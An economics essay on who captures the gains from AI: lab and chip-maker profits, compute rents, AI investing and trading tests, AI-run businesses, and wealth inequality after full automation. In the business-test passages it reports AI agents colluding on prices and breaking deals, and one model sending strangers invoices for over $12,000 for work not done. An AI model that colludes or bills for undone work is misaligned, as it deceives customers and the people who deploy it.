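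OpenAI's improvement is limited, because its loss still grew in dollars. Over that quarter, its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and its adjusted loss by $0.8 billion, so its costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or roughly $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of those costs were for future models, but growth at this rate shrinks the loss only as a share of revenue.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) makes the most explicit case for a durable rent. Its simulations separate the return on robots, which competition keeps down, from the rent that the owner of an AI model charges for its intellectual property. In the main simulations, this rent takes about an eighth of all output. Wossnig argues that it could reach a quarter or even approach half, because AI owners may gain pricing power as the market concentrates, and because AI will do whole jobs instead of assisting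 people. In a country that imports its AI, the rent goes abroad as a licence fee, and foreigners gradually come to own most of the capital.

These shares are assumptions, so the simulation shows what would follow from a durable rent but not whether labs can keep one. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $108 billion a year, less than half a percent of US output. That figure includes sales outside the US and is before any costs.

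Competition from open-weight models is the main reason to doubt that the rent will last. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Suppose an open model does a job for $1 of computing. A lab's closed model costs the same to run but makes fewer mistakes, which saves the customer $3 of checking. The lab can charge up to $4 and keep $3. This is Ricardo's rent again, with the open model as the poorest field in use. When an open model makes as few mistakes as the lab's, competition pushes the lab's price down to $1 and customers keep the $3.

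Whether a lab profits from a model depends on how long its lead lasts and how much the lead cost. If a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $4 billion a quarter after running costs, the lab needs to stay ahead for two and a half quarters to break even. If rivals catch up after two, it loses $2 billion and has to train another model to regain its lead. Well-funded labs can cause each other such losses even without open models.

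Falling prices have not yet held back revenue much. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Lower prices therefore took away only about a tenth of the increase it would otherwise have had. Customers were evidently willing to pay for its models despite cheaper alternatives. Even if a model of equal quality were published, a lab could keep some of its advantage by offering products that are hard to leave or by keeping its best model for its own use.

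In the example, the owner of the chips earns $1 whichever model the customer chooses. Cheap models may even raise the rent on compute by leading people to run more AI. Strong competition between models therefore helps customers and the owners of bottlenecks but hurts the labs. Good open models would also lower the licence fees paid by a country that imports its AI, though it would still have to buy or rent the chips.

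### When machines build the factories

The profits of 2026 are evidence that a lab can have a very capable model and still pay much of its revenue to its suppliers. They are much weaker evidence of who would earn the most after full automation, because people still do most of the work in the current economy.

Much of the money chip makers earn also does not yet come from sales of AI services. Nvidia's data centre sales were $107.6 billion in the third quarter, about four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cloud companies use some of those chips for other customers and for their own products, but a good part of their spending is a bet on future demand. If investors lost confidence, the scarcity rent on chips could disappear before anyone built another factory. We therefore can't use Nvidia's current share of the industry's profits to forecast what compute will earn once customers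 have to pay for all of it.

If full automation let robots build chip factories and power plants in months, each shortage would end sooner, unless demand grew just as quickly or a fixed resource such as land limited construction. With shorter shortages, the rents on chips and memory would be brief, and predicting which machine would be scarce next would be much harder than it is now.

Even short-lived rents can have a lasting effect on who owns assets. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the third quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won, or $75 billion, for 2026. Shareholders can use that money to buy land, power plants or shares in other companies, which they will still own when memory is cheap again.

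## How a capable AI would divide its effort among investments

A capable AI could decide how to invest the chip profits or land rents that owners collect. It would divide a limited amount of money and compute among power plants, mines, software companies and other investments. The basic rule is to move resources from projects where the last unit earns less to projects where it earns more, until the last unit earns the same in every project.

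The return on the last unit invested matters because returns fall as a project reaches its limits. The first drilling rig at a mine might earn 50 percent a year and the tenth only 2 percent, because the other nine are already working the best ore. An AI that looked only at the mine's average return would send it too many rigs.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort, which could be robots, research or both, and two sites that hold 1 and 4 units of a scarce resource. Output at each site is

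output = √(effort × resource)

and one more unit of effort adds ½ × √(resource/effort). If the AI splits its effort evenly, the poorer site produces 7.1 and the richer one 14.1, or 21.2 in total. But the last unit adds only 0.07 at the poorer site and 0.14 at the richer one, so it pays to move some effort across. The gain runs out at a split of 20 and 80, where the last unit adds about 0.11 at both sites and total output is 22.4. Moving everything to the richer site would cut output to 20.

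Effort also has to earn as much as it could elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, the economy has a fixed amount of compute at any moment, so compute used to study a mine can't also be used to design a drug. If each unit of effort could earn 0.2 outside the two sites, the AI should use about 6 units at the poorer site and 25 at the richer one, and rent out the other 69. If each unit could earn only 0.1 outside, the AI should use all 100 units at the two sites and rent another 25 to use there.

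The same applies to thinking about investments. A saver with $1,000 who pays $20 for an analysis that raises the return by one percentage point is $10 worse off after a year. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in late 2026, already isn't worth its price for many tasks. A capable AI would therefore leave much possible research undone. It would also have to allow for risk when comparing returns, and it could only estimate what the last unit will earn.

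### When everyone has more AI

If the AI's effort doubles to 200 units, it still divides them in proportion to the resource, 40 and 160. Output rises by 41 percent and the return per unit of effort falls by 29 percent. Total income from effort still rises, because there are twice as many units.

The result is very different if effort substitutes poorly for the resource. The square-root formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could be xr/(x + r), where x is total effort and r is the 5 units of the resource. The best split is again one to four. In the table, both inputs earn their marginal products.

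| | Elasticity 1: 100 units of effort | 200 units | Elasticity 0.5: 100 units of effort | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 22.4 | 31.6 | 4.76 | 4.88 |
| Return per unit of effort | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.0023 | 0.0006 |
| Total income from effort | 11.2 | 15.8 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Resource owners' income | 11.2 | 15.8 | 4.54 | 4.76 |

With the lower elasticity, doubling the effort halves the total income it earns, while the owners of the two sites gain about 5 percent. As with Trammell's oasis owners, each owner of AI still gains by adding more, and they lose only when they all add more.

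A more capable AI might avoid this by finding more of the resource. If doubling the effort also doubled the amount of ore discovered, output would double and the return per unit of effort would stay the same. The outcome depends on whether AI is better at finding new opportunities or at putting more effort into known ones.

### Who keeps the gain from skilful investing

Fund management already shows how competition can take away the gains from good investment decisions. Few mutual funds reliably beat the market, and last year's winners are not much more likely than others to win this year. Yet investors pour money into past winners, and successful managers get rich. Many economists concluded that the winners were lucky and the investors irrational.

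Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, show that the same facts fit skilled managers and rational investors. In their model, some managers can beat the market before costs, and everyone estimates each manager's skill from past returns. Costs rise faster than the size of the fund, because a large fund spreads its research thin and its trades move prices against it. Investors add money to a fund until its expected advantage over the market, after costs and fees, falls to zero.

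Suppose investors expect a manager to beat the market by 4 percent before costs, and active trading costs $20 million times the square of the fund's size in billions. The fund is most profitable at $1 billion, where it gains $40 million over the market and spends $20 million on trading. The manager can take the remaining $20 million with a 2 percent fee, leaving investors with what they would have earned in an index fund. A manager who could beat the market by 8 percent would run $2 billion and keep $80 million, four times as much, and the investors would again earn nothing extra.

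Low fees do not prove that investors keep the benefit of skill, because managers can also collect this money without charging a high fee. The first manager could earn the same $20 million by charging 1 percent, attracting $2 billion and putting half of it in an index fund.

An earlier version of the paper, Berk and Green (2002), compared the model with data on fund flows and survival, which were consistent with about 80 percent of active managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model is wrong when investment gains or losses push a fund away from its best size, and proposes a different one. His criticism is about how funds change over time, so it doesn't affect the single-year example above.

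In Berk and Green's model, managers keep the surplus because their skill is scarce. If any saver could run an equally skilled AI for the cost of the compute, managers could no longer charge for skill. But savers would end up with little of the 4 percent, because many more advisers would be looking for the same underpriced shares and their buying would push up the prices.

The surplus would go to whoever originally owned the investment opportunity. Suppose a mineral deposit would be worth $100 million once developed, development costs $60 million, and the present owner would sell for $10 million. If only one investor has an adviser good enough to see this, that investor can buy the deposit for a little over $10 million and make nearly $30 million. If ten investors have such advisers, they bid the price up towards $40 million and the original owner makes the money. Investors then earn an ordinary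 return, as they did when skill was scarce, but the surplus that made the fund manager rich goes to the owner of the deposit.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

Competition between AI investors can't remove every reward for research. If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, and then prices would have no way to reflect that information. Grossman and Stiglitz modelled this puzzle in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

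Some traders in the model pay a cost c to learn part of what a share will return. The rest look only at its price. When the informed traders learn good news they buy, the price rises, and the others can guess that the news was good. But the number of shares on the market also varies for unrelated reasons, so the others can never be sure why the price moved. Traders keep switching between the two groups until research brings in just enough to cover its cost. At that point, the fraction of the informed traders' knowledge that the price reveals (measured as a squared correlation) is

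1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n compares how much of the variation in returns research can predict with how much it can't. If the two are equal, n is 1. With ac at 0.1, the price reveals 78 percent of what the informed traders know. If AI makes research ten times cheaper, that rises to 98 percent. It reaches 100 percent only if research is free.

When research is cheap, the people who do it make prices more accurate, which also helps savers who do none. Grossman and Stiglitz also expect trading to nearly stop when research is very cheap, because almost everyone then believes the same thing. If investors all had equally good AI advisers, they might not trade stocks much.

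The model is less helpful on whether rich investors would do better than poor ones, because all its traders face the same cost of research and their wealth doesn't affect how many shares they want. In reality, someone with $100 million to invest can apply the same research to far more shares than someone with $1,000.

### Whether equally good advice means equal returns

The strongest claim about AI advisers is that they will freeze the distribution of wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument, from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. Once AI does all work, including starting companies, everyone will have roughly equally good investment advisers and so earn the same rate of return. Someone who starts with $1 million will then always be a thousand times richer than someone who starts with $1,000.

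Even identical advisers would not give everyone the same return, because some people accept more risk than others. The claim also assumes that advice costs rich and poor the same share of what it earns them, and that both can know the same things, act at the same time and buy the same assets.

Spending on advice is probably the easiest of these to equalise. If an analysis costs $50,000 and raises the annual return by half a percentage point, it is worth buying only for someone with more than $10 million. If AI cuts the cost to $50, it is worth buying for anyone with more than $10,000. A rich investor can then buy a thousand analyses for the old price, but each extra one is likely to add less than the one before. Small savers can also pool their money. If 100,000 people with $10,000 each do so, the original $50,000 analysis costs them 50 cents each and earns each of them $50 a year.

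Past returns suggest that size helps investors. Trammell cites Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. Piketty argued that this was because bigger funds can hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments. Cheap AI would reduce the first advantage, since everyone could afford a good manager.

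A capable AI would do less to overcome small savers' lack of access to private companies. Trammell points out that a good part of each year's growth comes from young companies that expand very quickly, often by taking customers from older ones. Most are still private at that stage, so the gains go to founders, early employees and large private investors. A small saver's AI might identify the best startup but be unable to buy shares in it.

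AI could weaken some of the reasons for this exclusion. When much of a company's value lies in secret technology, small investors can't check what they are buying, so they offer less than a large investor who can investigate. Publishing the details would let everyone check but would also help competitors. Trammell thinks AI could make such technology easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool many small savings into one large investment. He still doubts that the gap in returns will close completely, partly because private markets have been growing. Large publicly traded companies also own stakes in private ones, which gives small savers some indirect access.

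Information that arrives early can be worth more than good analysis. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. On 178 headlines that came out after the market had closed, the rule would have made 1.03 percent per trade for an investor who had known the news before the close, and lost 0.08 percent per trade for one who traded the next morning. An AI developer that used a new model for its own investments before releasing it could have a similar advantage, because prices would already have moved by the time customers got the model.

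The equal-returns claim is therefore most convincing for large public companies, whose shares anyone can buy and whose prices many advisers watch. It is much weaker for private companies, trades based on secret information, and the period just after a new AI model comes out, where rich investors already have an advantage.

### How well AI systems trade

If better AI brought better returns regardless of what AI other investors had, the AI systems of 2026 should already beat simple investment rules. Wang tested six small and mid-size language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 91 runs. In each run, a model had $100,000 to invest among 56 large American companies and could trade after every fifth day. The runs covered most of 2026, the falling market of 2022 and the crash and recovery of 2020. In half the setups, Wang replaced names and dates with codes, because a model might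 remember what happened to a company. When asked to recall how shares had moved in parts of 2022, one model got the direction right 75 percent of the time.

The table shows results from the runs with hidden names. SPY is a fund that follows the S&P 500 index. The trend-following rule uses averages of past prices, not AI.

| Period | Range of the six models' average returns | SPY | Trend-following rule |
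|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| 2022 | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% |
| 2020 | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% | 67.4% |

The models did well in 2022 mostly because they held a lot of cash. In 2020 the same caution hurt their returns. They held 69 percent of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14 percent at the bottom and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery had happened.

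To separate skill from market movements, Wang calculated each run's alpha, the return left after accounting for the market and for common investing styles such as buying recent winners. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3 percent a year. A single year is too short to detect a modest advantage, so the average is more informative than any one run. The models did about as well when Wang removed the news or gave them news about the wrong company.

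Other tests had similar results. *From Knowing to Doing (2026)* tested language models on 300 large Chinese companies and found that market movements and investment style explained most of the models' returns. The best model had almost no stock-picking skill. *LiveOption (2026)* tested models on trading options, which are contracts whose value depends on how a share price moves, and the typical result in every task was a loss.

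Agents that ordinary users set up have done no better. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts that used one AI model to trade highly speculative cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days. Only 16 percent ended in profit, and each trade carried a 2.3 percent fee. From June to August 2026, they followed a second group of several hundred agents, most of which traded pretend money at real prices. In one week, 15 percent of these agents were in profit, compared with 53 percent of human traders on the same exchange. The human traders were drawn from a leaderboard, so they may have been better than average.

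These accounts are also evidence that people with equally good AI advisers would not all earn the same returns. Every account in the first group had the same AI, but of the 87 owners who only adjusted its settings and never gave it written instructions, 41 percent made a profit. Those who profited may have been more experienced or luckier. In the second group, a risk-tolerance setting largely determined how much an agent borrowed to trade, and the agents typically bet five times their stake whether the market was calm or volatile. Even without such differences, two users of the same model can get different returns by luck. In Wang's test, runs that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

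Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, so better models did not make better trades, at least over a few hours or days.

The best result for an AI trader comes from Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*. Their system gained 34.5 percent in a practice account between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4 percent, but its largest fall was bigger than SPY's. The system combined language models with a rule that buys shares whose prices have been rising, and it fell back on fixed rules when needed. Wang's trend-following rule also beat SPY in 2026 without any AI, so we can't tell from the raw return how much the language models contributed.

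### How well AI systems run businesses

Running a business might seem a better use of a capable AI than trying to outguess other investors, because a business can earn money by making something people want. The newest test is *Make Me a Million-Bench* from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents by letting them run businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of the most capable models each invented and ran five real businesses, starting on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 for each. The models had bank accounts, websites, email and advertising, but they could not contact strangers to sell to them and had to deliver within 24 hours.

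| Model | Average loss per business | Sales | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of compute, so leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have been better. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising, and it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Fable found real customers, mainly for building permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, but only 1.7 percent of clicks on its adverts led to sales, compared with about 4 percent typically for businesses run by people.

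Few people would make a profit in the first seventy-seven hours of a business either. Someone who pays for adverts in the first week usually hopes that customers will come back.

An earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Running them cost about $2,800, more than their combined starting money of $2,100, and they spent another $360 on purchases. One model sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done, and the company later voided them. Almost all of the models chose to sleep for most of the time, which probably limited the losses because running them cost more than they earned.

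Longer tests have gone better in some ways. In 2025, according to Futurism, an AI that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices went broke buying things like a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with people to make and serve the coffee. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the agent hired staff, found suppliers and got a permit for outdoor tables. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. About a month after opening, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

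The café was still losing money in November. It made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). A human manager would have cost even more, but with so few sales the café could hardly afford any manager.

AI systems do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, deal with refunds and cope with late deliveries. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average over five runs, and the tenth-best model with $7,343. The best score had been rising by about $820 a month. These scores are still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could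 reach, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Better models clearly earn more in this simulation, but Barton and colleagues found no difference between models in trading. One likely reason is that the simulated customers and suppliers don't improve when the models do, whereas the people and programs on the other side of a financial trade may be using the same AI.

Andon Labs has also run a version with rivals, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Three models ran competing machines on the same busy street and could email each other. They soon tried to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. When a cartel breaks down like this, customers pay less, so they get some of the gain from better AI managers.

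## How ownership gaps widen or settle after automation

Chip profits, land rents and early investments in AI will shape inequality for a long time only if their owners can keep their share of a growing economy. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) gives a simple model of when they can. In this model, the world uses this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls a resource also controls what it produces. If everyone reinvests everything, the economy grows but each owner's share stays the same, so someone with 1 percent of the world's resources will still have 1 percent a century later.

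Shares change when some owners spend part of their returns. Suppose every investment earns 10 percent a year, and the owner of that 1 percent reinvests all of it while everyone else spends half. After 50 years the patient owner has 9 percent of the world's resources, and after 100 years about half. Eventually patient owners have nearly everything, and the distribution stops changing again.

Christiano calls this model naive and doesn't think it describes the past. He believes the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, because people have always been the most important resource and the owners of everything else could not control the next generation.

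### Why people dilute fortunes and machines might not

When workers save part of their wages, they can reduce existing owners' share of capital. In Christiano's example, someone who owns 1 percent of all capital receives only about 0.3 percent of the world's income, because most income goes to workers. If everyone saves the same fraction of income and the capital stock grows by 3 percent a year, that owner's share of capital halves about every 34 years. After full automation, an owner of 1 percent of the capital would also own 1 percent of the machines that do the work and receive about 1 percent of all income, so their share would stop shrinking.

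Death also dilutes fortunes, because the money passes to heirs or managers whose aims differ a little more from the original owner's with each handover. A machine manager could share the owner's aims exactly and keep running indefinitely. Children also grow up with values their parents didn't choose, whereas owners might be able to set the values of new machines. Christiano's remaining reason is that governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. He thinks this could change if machines gain political representation, because an owner with 1 percent of the machines would have 1 percent of the machine voters on their side.

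The argument about wages follows directly from full automation. The others require that owners can give machines exactly the values they want, which Christiano thinks will probably be possible, but only eventually. He also warns that much of the influence could pass to machines with alien values. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi considers this a much bigger problem than inequality among people. He argues that if AIs can own property, they will end up with all the capital, because those that invest for the best returns will outgrow every human owner.

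### Who owns what in 2026

Ownership is already very unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The table gives more recent Federal Reserve data, for the first half of 2026, from Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

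| Households ranked by wealth | Share of all wealth | Share of stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | about 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 36% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

If all households within each group were equally rich, the wealth column would give a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Differences within the groups raise the coefficient, so the true figure must be higher. Trammell originally used 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and switched to 0.75 after UBS took the report offline. Based on the Fed's data, his first figure may have been closer.

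For stocks, the same calculation gives 0.87, slightly below Trammell's 0.9. He gives the next 40 percent of households only 6 percent of stocks in 2023, while the Federal Reserve now puts their share that year at about 12 percent. The true coefficient could still be well over 0.9, as he believes, because 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. In 2025, only 19 percent of families owned any directly (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

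Rich and poor households also own different kinds of assets. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the top 0.1 percent have $16.2 trillion in stocks and funds and nearly $2 trillion in real estate, or about $8 of stocks and funds for every $1 of property. The bottom half of households have roughly $7 of property for every $1 of stocks.

Much of that property belongs, in effect, to lenders. In the third quarter of 2025, the bottom half owned real estate worth $4.8 trillion and owed $3.1 trillion in mortgages, according to the Federal Reserve's *Real Estate Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) and *Home mortgages Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). Trammell expects ordinary houses to gain little value from automation. If their homes lost a fifth of their value, these households would lose nearly $1 trillion of the $1.75 trillion they have left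 after mortgages.

Stock owners have already gained from the AI boom. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that the value of American households' shares rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Trammell calculates that if all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to around 0.75. It would rise further if companies gained more value than houses.

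### Four conditions for inequality to settle

Trammell writes that income inequality would then stop growing if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. As an illustration, he suggests that the Gini coefficient might settle at 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

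Equal taxes matter because a tax that rises with wealth would narrow the gaps, while loopholes for the rich would widen them. A war or a reckless heir can narrow the gaps by destroying a large fortune, but ordinary luck widens them. Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth and has an equal chance of earning 10 or 30 percent on it each year. After 20 years, someone with fifteen good years is more than five times as rich as someone with five. About one person in fifty would have at least fifteen good years.

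Christiano thinks random losses change little, because losses that destroy wealth only slow growth, and when someone else gains what an owner loses, a large owner can expect to gain a proportional share of other people's losses. This argument holds for owners who spread their money over many investments. Someone with a single house or small business can't do that, so random events would keep creating gaps at the bottom even if the largest fortunes stayed in proportion.

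### What a higher saving rate does

Small differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. Suppose two owners start with $1 million each. One reinvests 90 percent of each year's return and the other 60 percent.

| Annual return | Heavy saver after 20 years | Lighter saver after 20 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | 1.3 to 1 |
| 30% | $119 million | $27 million | 4.35 to 1 |

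With a 30 percent return, the heavy saver's wealth grows by 27 percent a year and the lighter saver's by 18 percent. With a 5 percent return, the rates are 4.5 and 3 percent.

The lighter saver spends four times as much in the first year. After 19 years at a 30 percent return, the heavy saver is both richer and able to spend more. At 5 percent this takes 96 years, so in most families an heir would have spent the money by then.

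A 30 percent return isn't extreme for these models. In Korinek and Suh's basic simulation, capital earns 40 percent after depreciation once machines can do everything. The comparison assumes that the return doesn't fall as owners save, which is what Trammell expects once machines no longer need workers.

Rich people have tended to save a larger fraction of their income than poor people. Piketty's explanation was that they spend a smaller share of it on necessities. Trammell doubts that this is the main reason, because the pattern continues far above the income at which anyone struggles to pay for food. His argument doesn't depend on the reason, though. If some people keep saving more than others, they will eventually be among the richest.

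### Returns that small savers can't get

Small savers mostly can't buy shares in private companies, however good their AI advisers are. The fraction of American corporate capital in such companies rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time Trammell wrote. He expects companies to have even less reason to sell shares to the public if wealth becomes more concentrated. A company goes public, despite the cost, mainly to reach a larger pool of money. If a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else's savings would add too little to that pool to justify the cost.

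A moderate difference in returns adds up quickly. If a large investor earns 36 percent a year in private companies, a small saver earns 30 percent in public ones, and both reinvest three quarters of their returns, the ratio between their fortunes doubles in about 20 years, for example from 1,000 to 2,000, without either making a mistake.

### The end of fortunes made by founders

Founders and early employees currently disrupt this process. If they hold 40 percent of a startup that grows to be worth $10 billion, $4 billion goes to people who may have started with very little, and $6 billion to investors who were already rich. If AI systems found and run the company, the people who paid for the computing can own all $10 billion. Trammell writes that this turnover among the rich will disappear when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people own and pass down.

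The households at the top of the distribution change, which overall figures can't show. The top 0.1 percent's wealth more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, but the Fed counts whoever is in the group each quarter and doesn't follow the same households. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that some of today's biggest companies rose from obscurity and enabled their owners and top workers to overtake other rich people. The group can therefore hold a record share of wealth even as many households enter and leave it.

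The last years before full automation could produce more new fortunes than usual, because shares in AI companies may rise much faster than everything else. The people who got rich then would be the last to do so through their own work, and afterwards their fortunes would grow along with the old ones.

### Inheritance without wages

Today most people build up wealth during their working lives and spend it in retirement. Their savings also help the next generation, because the extra capital raises young people's wages. After full automation, someone whose parents leave nothing has no wage to save from and, without government support, no way to start building wealth. Trammell expects a child's eventual wealth to depend on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction of it they pass on. If one couple leaves 90 percent of its wealth to an only child and an equally rich couple leaves 60 percent,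 split equally among three children, the only child gets four and a half times as much as each of the three.

Today, an heir who wastes a fortune can still work for a living, and so can the heir's children. If people could no longer earn wages, the loss would be close to permanent, so Trammell expects families to put more money into trusts that stop descendants from spending it. AI could help by running these trusts exactly as their founders instructed.

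Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, which limits their growth when returns are around 5 percent. If returns were 30 percent, a foundation could spend the required 5 percent and still double about every three years.

Parents would also have reason to hand over money earlier. Trammell warns that if people live much longer and inherit late, they could be poor for most of their lives and enormously rich for the last two or three decades. He cites research suggesting that people had meant to spend around half of the money they leave behind but died too early. thezvi doubts that inheritance would matter in such a world, because he expects AI to solve ageing and disease. If he is right, fortunes wouldn't pass to heirs who might waste or divide them, and the people who are rich when full automation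 arrives may stay rich.

### How much risk to take

Two owners who save equally and have access to the same investments can still end up with very different wealth if they take different amounts of risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on a risky investment to maximise the average growth rate of wealth over many rounds (technically, the expected logarithm of wealth).

Suppose an investment doubles the money put into it 60 percent of the time and loses it all 40 percent of the time. For a bet like this, the rule is to stake a share of one's wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20 percent here. The table shows what happens to $1 after 100 such bets if the investor wins 60 of them.

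| Stake as a fraction of wealth | Average gain per bet | Result with 60 wins out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $4.50 |
| 20% (Kelly rule) | 4% | $7.49 |
| 40% | 8% | $0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | $0 |

Investors who stake 40 percent gain more per bet on average, but only because a few are very lucky, and the typical investor loses money. Those who stake only 10 percent are safe but fall behind.

Trammell predicts from this that if everyone saves equally and can make the same investments, and at least some people follow something close to the Kelly rule, those people's share of all wealth will almost certainly approach 100 percent eventually. This may take a long time. In the example, the Kelly investor is only 1.7 times as rich as the more cautious one after 100 bets.

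Poor investors who follow the rule cannot catch up with rich ones who also follow it. Trammell advises anyone who wants a meaningful share of the future to take unusually large risks while still far from the top, even though they will probably lose everything. An investor with $1,000 who stakes everything ten times in a row has a 0.6 percent chance of ending up with just over $1 million. If a million people tried this with independent bets, about 6,000 would become millionaires and the rest would have nothing. Lucky people could therefore still rise after automation, but this kind of mobility comes with more inequality.

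### Countries that start with little capital

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have had many workers and too little equipment, so imported machines and methods could raise output quickly. Full automation would end this advantage, and Trammell expects each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it starts with.

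Suppose a poor country has a tenth of a rich country's capital per worker and the same technology. If capital receives a third of income and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, each worker in the poor country produces 46 percent as much as a worker in the rich country. A machine in the poor country earns 4.6 times as much, which gives investors a strong reason to send more. If output is instead proportional to capital, the poor country produces about 10 percent as much per person, and a machine earns the same in both places. Foreign companies might still build robot factories in the poor country, but most of the profits would go to their owners abroad.

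Natural resources could attract some investment. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, and Trammell observes that local labour has little to do with that choice. But natural resources earn too little of the world's income to attract similar investment to most poor countries.

High returns would also let a poor country catch up by saving. If both countries earned 30 percent, and the poor country reinvested 90 percent of its return while the rich country reinvested 60 percent, the poor country would close a tenfold gap in about 31 years. But its people would at first have to live on one fortieth of what people in the rich country spend. High returns are also of limited use to poor households, because they need most of their income to live on.

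### Whether families, space or abundance would undo the gaps

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has given several reasons to doubt that early differences in wealth would last or matter. Some are about taxes and whether property would survive, and most of the others are about how people would live in a very rich world.

Large families have broken up many fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. Alexander notes that this division reduces inequality less when returns are high, which is true if we compare the heirs with people who own nothing. A fortune that grows by 18 percent a year becomes 143 times as large in 30 years, so each of four heirs would be 36 times as rich as their parent was. But relative to other owners, whose fortunes grow just as fast, each heir would be only a quarter as rich as the parent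 was.

Even so, a family that starts a thousand times richer than other owners and has twice as many children as they do in each generation would need ten generations, or about three centuries, to come down to the others' level. Artificial wombs and robot nannies could speed this up, since a trillionaire who had a million children would leave them a million dollars each. Alexander doubts this will matter much, because other rich people will keep their fortunes together. Trammell's argument about saving supports him, since the undivided fortunes would make up a growing share of total wealth.

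Alexander also thinks that settling space could make inequality matter less. With about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, most worlds would have no billionaire. Poor people might live among others like themselves, or choose between colonies whose owners compete to attract them. This would change how much inequality people see around them, but if the billionaires divided the stars equally, each would still own more than 130 million.

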